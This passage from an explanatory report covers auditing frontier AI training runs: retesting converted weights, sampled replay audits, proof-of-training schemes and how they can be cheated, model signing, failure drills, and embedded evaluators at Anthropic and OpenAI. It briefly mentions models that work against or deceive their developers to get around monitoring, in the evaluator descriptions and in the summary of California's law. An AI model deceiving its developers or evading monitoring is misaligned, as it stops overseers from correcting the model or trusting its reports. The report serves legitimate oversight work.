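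Test results should also include the version of the tools and sandbox that the model used, because this software can affect how well the model performs. At a conference in October 2026, Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face said that better surrounding software could let a weaker model outperform a stronger one, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

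### Compressed and converted weights

Developers often compress a finished model by storing each parameter in fewer bits (quantisation). If the example run's developer stored each parameter in one byte, the 2-terabyte working copy would shrink to about 1 terabyte and have a different hash. Poolside made versions of XS.2 in three compressed formats, so one training run can produce four sets of weights that people might use.

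*CropCop*, a plant-disease project, tests the model again after each conversion. Its final result applies only to one file, identified by its SHA-256 hash. The last conversion, from a compressed model to the file that would run on a phone, changed the top prediction for 6 of 16,363 test images.

Six changes are few for a model that makes one choice per image, but a language model makes a choice for every token. If each token had the same chance of changing, about 31 percent of 1,000-token answers would contain at least one change (1 − (1 − 6/16,363)¹⁰⁰⁰). Most of those changes might be harmless. The calculation is only an illustration, but it means that a tiny error rate per choice can't justify skipping the tests on a converted model.

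An average can also hide a decline in one category. In *CropCop*, the model's overall accuracy was 98.46 percent both before compression and in the final file, but the final version missed more cases of fruit disease. A safety test should compare the model before compression with the final file category by category.

Retesting is affordable. By the earlier estimate, one replica of the example run can complete a test of 1,000 attempts in about an hour, so testing four versions would take about 8,200 GPU-hours, or $16,000 at $2 per GPU-hour. An auditor can also repeat the conversion. If the conversion software is deterministic, the same weights, settings and code must produce a file with the same hash. A matching hash proves where the file came from, but not that it behaves like the original.

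### Audit by replay

An auditor can check the training calculations by loading an old checkpoint, rerunning the steps that came after it on healthy hardware with deterministic settings, and comparing the final hash with the recorded one. Nobody will repeat a whole run, so the auditor has to choose a sample of steps.

Suppose the auditor divides the example run into 300 segments of about 860 steps, three of which contain an error, and replays 30 at random. The chance of missing all three is

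(270 × 269 × 268) / (300 × 299 × 298) = 0.73

So the audit has a 27 percent chance of finding at least one. To raise that to 95 percent, the auditor would have to replay 189 segments, or 63 percent of the run. Random replay is much better at finding widespread errors:

| Bad segments out of 300 | Chance that 30 random replays find at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 3 | 27% |
| 10 | 66% |
| 30 | 96% |

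Replaying even these thirty segments, a tenth of the run, would take about 4.7 million GPU-hours, or $9.4 million. The auditor also needs each segment's starting checkpoint, but the storage schedule suggested earlier keeps only 30 checkpoints by the end of the run. Keeping all 300 would take 4.2 petabytes and cost about $84,000 a month. Alternatively, the auditor could replay segments during the run, before the software deletes their checkpoints.

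An auditor who replays a segment of training on healthy hardware can detect a GPU's error without needing the GPU to fail again. If the GPU made an error in that segment, the replay will get a different answer and the hashes won't match. Finding a faulty GPU by repeating the work on it does require another failure. Zheng and colleagues estimate that if a GPU's errors show in only one step out of 10,000, this search takes almost as much computing as three full training runs.

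It is better to replay segments that follow a restart that changed something, such as the layout after a lost hall or the version of the code, than to replay segments next to any restart. The example run restarts about every 460 steps, so some 85 percent of its segments contain a restart, and choosing those hardly narrows the search. Suppose 30 segments follow such changes. The table shows the chance of finding at least one of three independent errors.

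| Share of errors in those 30 segments | Replay 30 at random | Replay those 30 | Replay 15 of those and 15 others |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 0% | 16% |
| 10% (no clustering) | 27% | 27% | 27% |
| 50% | 27% | 88% | 62% |

No published figures show which row is right. Errors in loading a checkpoint happen at restarts, but a worn chip can make errors at any time, so it makes sense to sample both restarts and other parts of the run.

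A replay should start from a checkpoint that the original run saved and then continued past without restarting. A bug in the software that loads checkpoints will then affect only the replay, and the hashes will differ. If the original run had also restarted from that checkpoint, the bug would do the same damage both times and the hashes would match. A 100-step test takes about 18,000 GPU-hours, or $36,000.

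Few auditors have 32,768 GPUs, so most would have to use the developer's. The developer should hand over the final hash of the lineage record before the auditor picks the segments, because a dishonest developer could otherwise correct only those segments.

### Proofs of training and signed models

Researchers have tried to turn replay into a formal proof. In the scheme from *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021), the trainer saves checkpoints, settings and the order of the data. A verifier then repeats the steps that changed the parameters most and accepts small differences, since different hardware rounds differently. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2023) describes ways to cheat, including arranging the log so that the verifier picks only honest steps. Choosing steps at random makes this harder. The tolerance is also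 a problem for an audit of hardware faults, because it could hide small errors from a faulty chip.

A cryptographic proof would let a verifier confirm the training without repeating it or seeing the data. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) reports that generating the proof took about 15 minutes per training step for an image model with 10 million parameters and 16 images per step. The example model has 100,000 times as many parameters. If proving time grew in proportion, one step with only 16 pieces of text would take almost three years to prove, so the method would have to become far faster before a large developer could use it.

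Signing a model takes much less time. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released version 1.0 of its model-signing tool in 2025. The tool hashes every file in a model and digitally signs the list of hashes. Anyone can then check who signed the model and whether a file has changed since. Hashing 2 terabytes at 2 gigabytes per second takes about 17 minutes on one server, or a few seconds if 256 servers share the work.

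A developer can sign a corrupted model, so a signature proves nothing about how the developer trained or tested it. If the testers also sign their results and include the hash of the weights, users can confirm that the file they received is the one the testers examined.

### Rehearsing the loss

A developer can test its records by causing a failure on purpose. Staff cut the power to part of a test cluster, write down what they did, and seal the note. Colleagues who haven't read the note then try to reconstruct the event from the records alone.

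| When staff cut the power | What the record should contain | Sign of a problem |
|---|---|---|
| During a save | An unfinished checkpoint and a restart from the one before | The run or a test script loads the unfinished checkpoint |
| During an update | The machines lost and the restart point or repeated step, with matching hashes on the surviving replicas | Surviving replicas with different hashes |
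| During a safety test | Each lost attempt marked as missing, and new attempts on the same weights hash | Zeros for lost attempts, or a score that hides how many finished |

A power cut at a random moment is unlikely to happen during an update. If the update takes 0.4 percent of each step, staff would need about 750 random cuts for a 95 percent chance of interrupting at least one update. It is easier to make the software pause halfway through an update and then cut the power. Staff should cut the power rather than just kill the program, which is a milder test.

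Staff can also plant other faults, such as an edited log entry, a reset step count or a test result with the wrong hash. If the checks find all ten planted faults, the result is encouraging but not conclusive, because a system that misses a quarter of such faults would still find all ten about 6 percent of the time.

A small cluster can't reproduce everything that happens when a data hall fails, such as thousands of servers reading from storage at once. Meta's deliberate removal of a replica on 98,000 GPUs is a better model, and a developer could do something similar at the start of a large run, when little work could be lost.

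### Who could do such an audit now

Until recently, outsiders mostly tested finished models through an online connection. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, argues that testing the final checkpoint could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Testing the final model could also miss a bad restart, which happens earlier and may leave no obvious trace.

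Anthropic and OpenAI have both given evaluators internal access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR staff would get employee-like access. EconoTimes reports that the team has six people and access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), such access lets evaluators watch models develop during training and verify that the company keeps its safety commitments. This access is broad enough to include a lineage record, but Anthropic adds that there are no standards yet for what evaluators should see.

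OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, names four assessors. Their tasks differ:

| Assessor | Task at OpenAI | Training records in the announced scope |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models work against their developers and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected training checkpoints, data and records of training interventions |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Checkpoints, episodes from training and tests, and monitoring records |
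| Transluce | How well OpenAI's alignment tests capture deception and similar behaviour | Transcripts from earlier training and test runs |
| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging training runs by analysing the model's internal activity | Not specified in detail |

The details for Apollo, METR and Goodfire come from OpenAI's descriptions, as quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Transluce sets out its own terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. The training records listed for these assessors would help an auditor, but the lists don't include restart histories, data positions or hardware logs. METR could perhaps notice a bad restart from the reinforcement learning run's checkpoints and episodes, but OpenAI hasn't asked it to look for one.

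The assessors may also find it hard to get more. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that the limits may keep Apollo from reaching a definite answer. Hardware auditors could face similar limits. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that in an earlier investigation, the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining the Hugging Face break-in but could not directly access the relevant infrastructure data.

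Charnock and colleagues recommend that embedded assessments cover at least the monitoring of AI agents inside the company, the agents' permissions, and model alignment. That list does not include the integrity of training runs, though they want assessments to expand into other areas. They also suggest unannounced visits as an option, which would suit a rehearsal.

An auditor who obtains these records may still be unable to publish them. Anthropic lists compute and training information as examples of what it considers too commercially sensitive to publish, and a lineage record contains a lot of both. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, although METR could still share its main conclusions about risk. Transluce is not allowed to publish any results about models that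 OpenAI uses only internally.

An audit of this kind can still produce statements that disclose little about the developer's methods. For example, "Every required safety result refers to the released weights" reveals nothing about how the developer trained the model. An assessor could also ask for the lineage record and report the response. Transluce has the right to request more access from OpenAI and to tell the public which requests OpenAI approved or declined.

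### What the law would require a developer to report

Incident-reporting laws mostly concern harm that has already happened. California's frontier AI act, SB 53, requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days of discovering it. The definition covers harm from a catastrophic risk, as well as death or injury caused by loss of control of a model or by unauthorised access or changes to its weights. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

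A corrupted training run is not an incident under the act unless the resulting model goes on to cause one. A missed safety check is not an incident either, but it could violate another part of the act, which requires large developers to follow their own published safety frameworks and bans materially false or misleading statements about whether they do. If the framework promised the test, missing it could be a violation even if nobody was hurt.

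The EU AI Act takes a similar approach. It requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents, which it defines by their results: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. A corrupted run that staff catch before release would not count. The act separately requires these providers to evaluate their models, so a missed test could breach that duty without being a reportable incident. Charnock and colleagues note that the EU's code of practice also requires signatories to have qualified outside evaluators test their models.

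An Illinois law, SB 315, comes closest to requiring this kind of audit. According to Charnock and colleagues, large developers must hire a third party every year to check their compliance with the law's safety framework requirements. An auditor could reasonably ask for the hashes behind each promised test, but their description of the requirement doesn't mention restarts or hardware failures.

Under these incident rules, a developer could lose a data hall, restart training from the wrong state, find the error before release and have no obvious duty to tell anyone. That is defensible if the fault did no harm, but it leaves other developers without the failure data they need to choose which training segments to replay.

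### Which record or test reveals each fault

| Fault | What reveals it |
|---|---|
| Torn checkpoint | A missing commit record or a shard that doesn't match its hash |
| Mixed checkpoint | Different step numbers in the manifest |
| Part of the training state lost in a restart | Separate hashes of each part before saving and after loading |
| Loading bug that affects every restart | Replay from a checkpoint that the run trained straight past |
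| Skipped or repeated text | The count and list of text shares |
| Wrong divisor after losing replicas | The number of replicas and the divisor, logged at every step |
| Chip error in one replica's own update | Parameter hashes that differ between replicas |
| Chip error in a gradient | Replay of the affected segment on healthy hardware |
| Lost test attempts scored as failures | The numbers of planned, finished and missing attempts |
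| Test skipped after a rollback | The list of tests due, compared with complete results |
| Test of a model the run discarded | A weights hash that is not among the released model's ancestors |
| Untested compressed copy | A released hash with no test results |
| Monitor that stopped during an outage | A gap in the monitor's regular signal |
| Later edit to the record | A broken hash chain or a mismatch with a deposited hash |
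| Event that nobody recorded | Scheduler, power and inventory logs |
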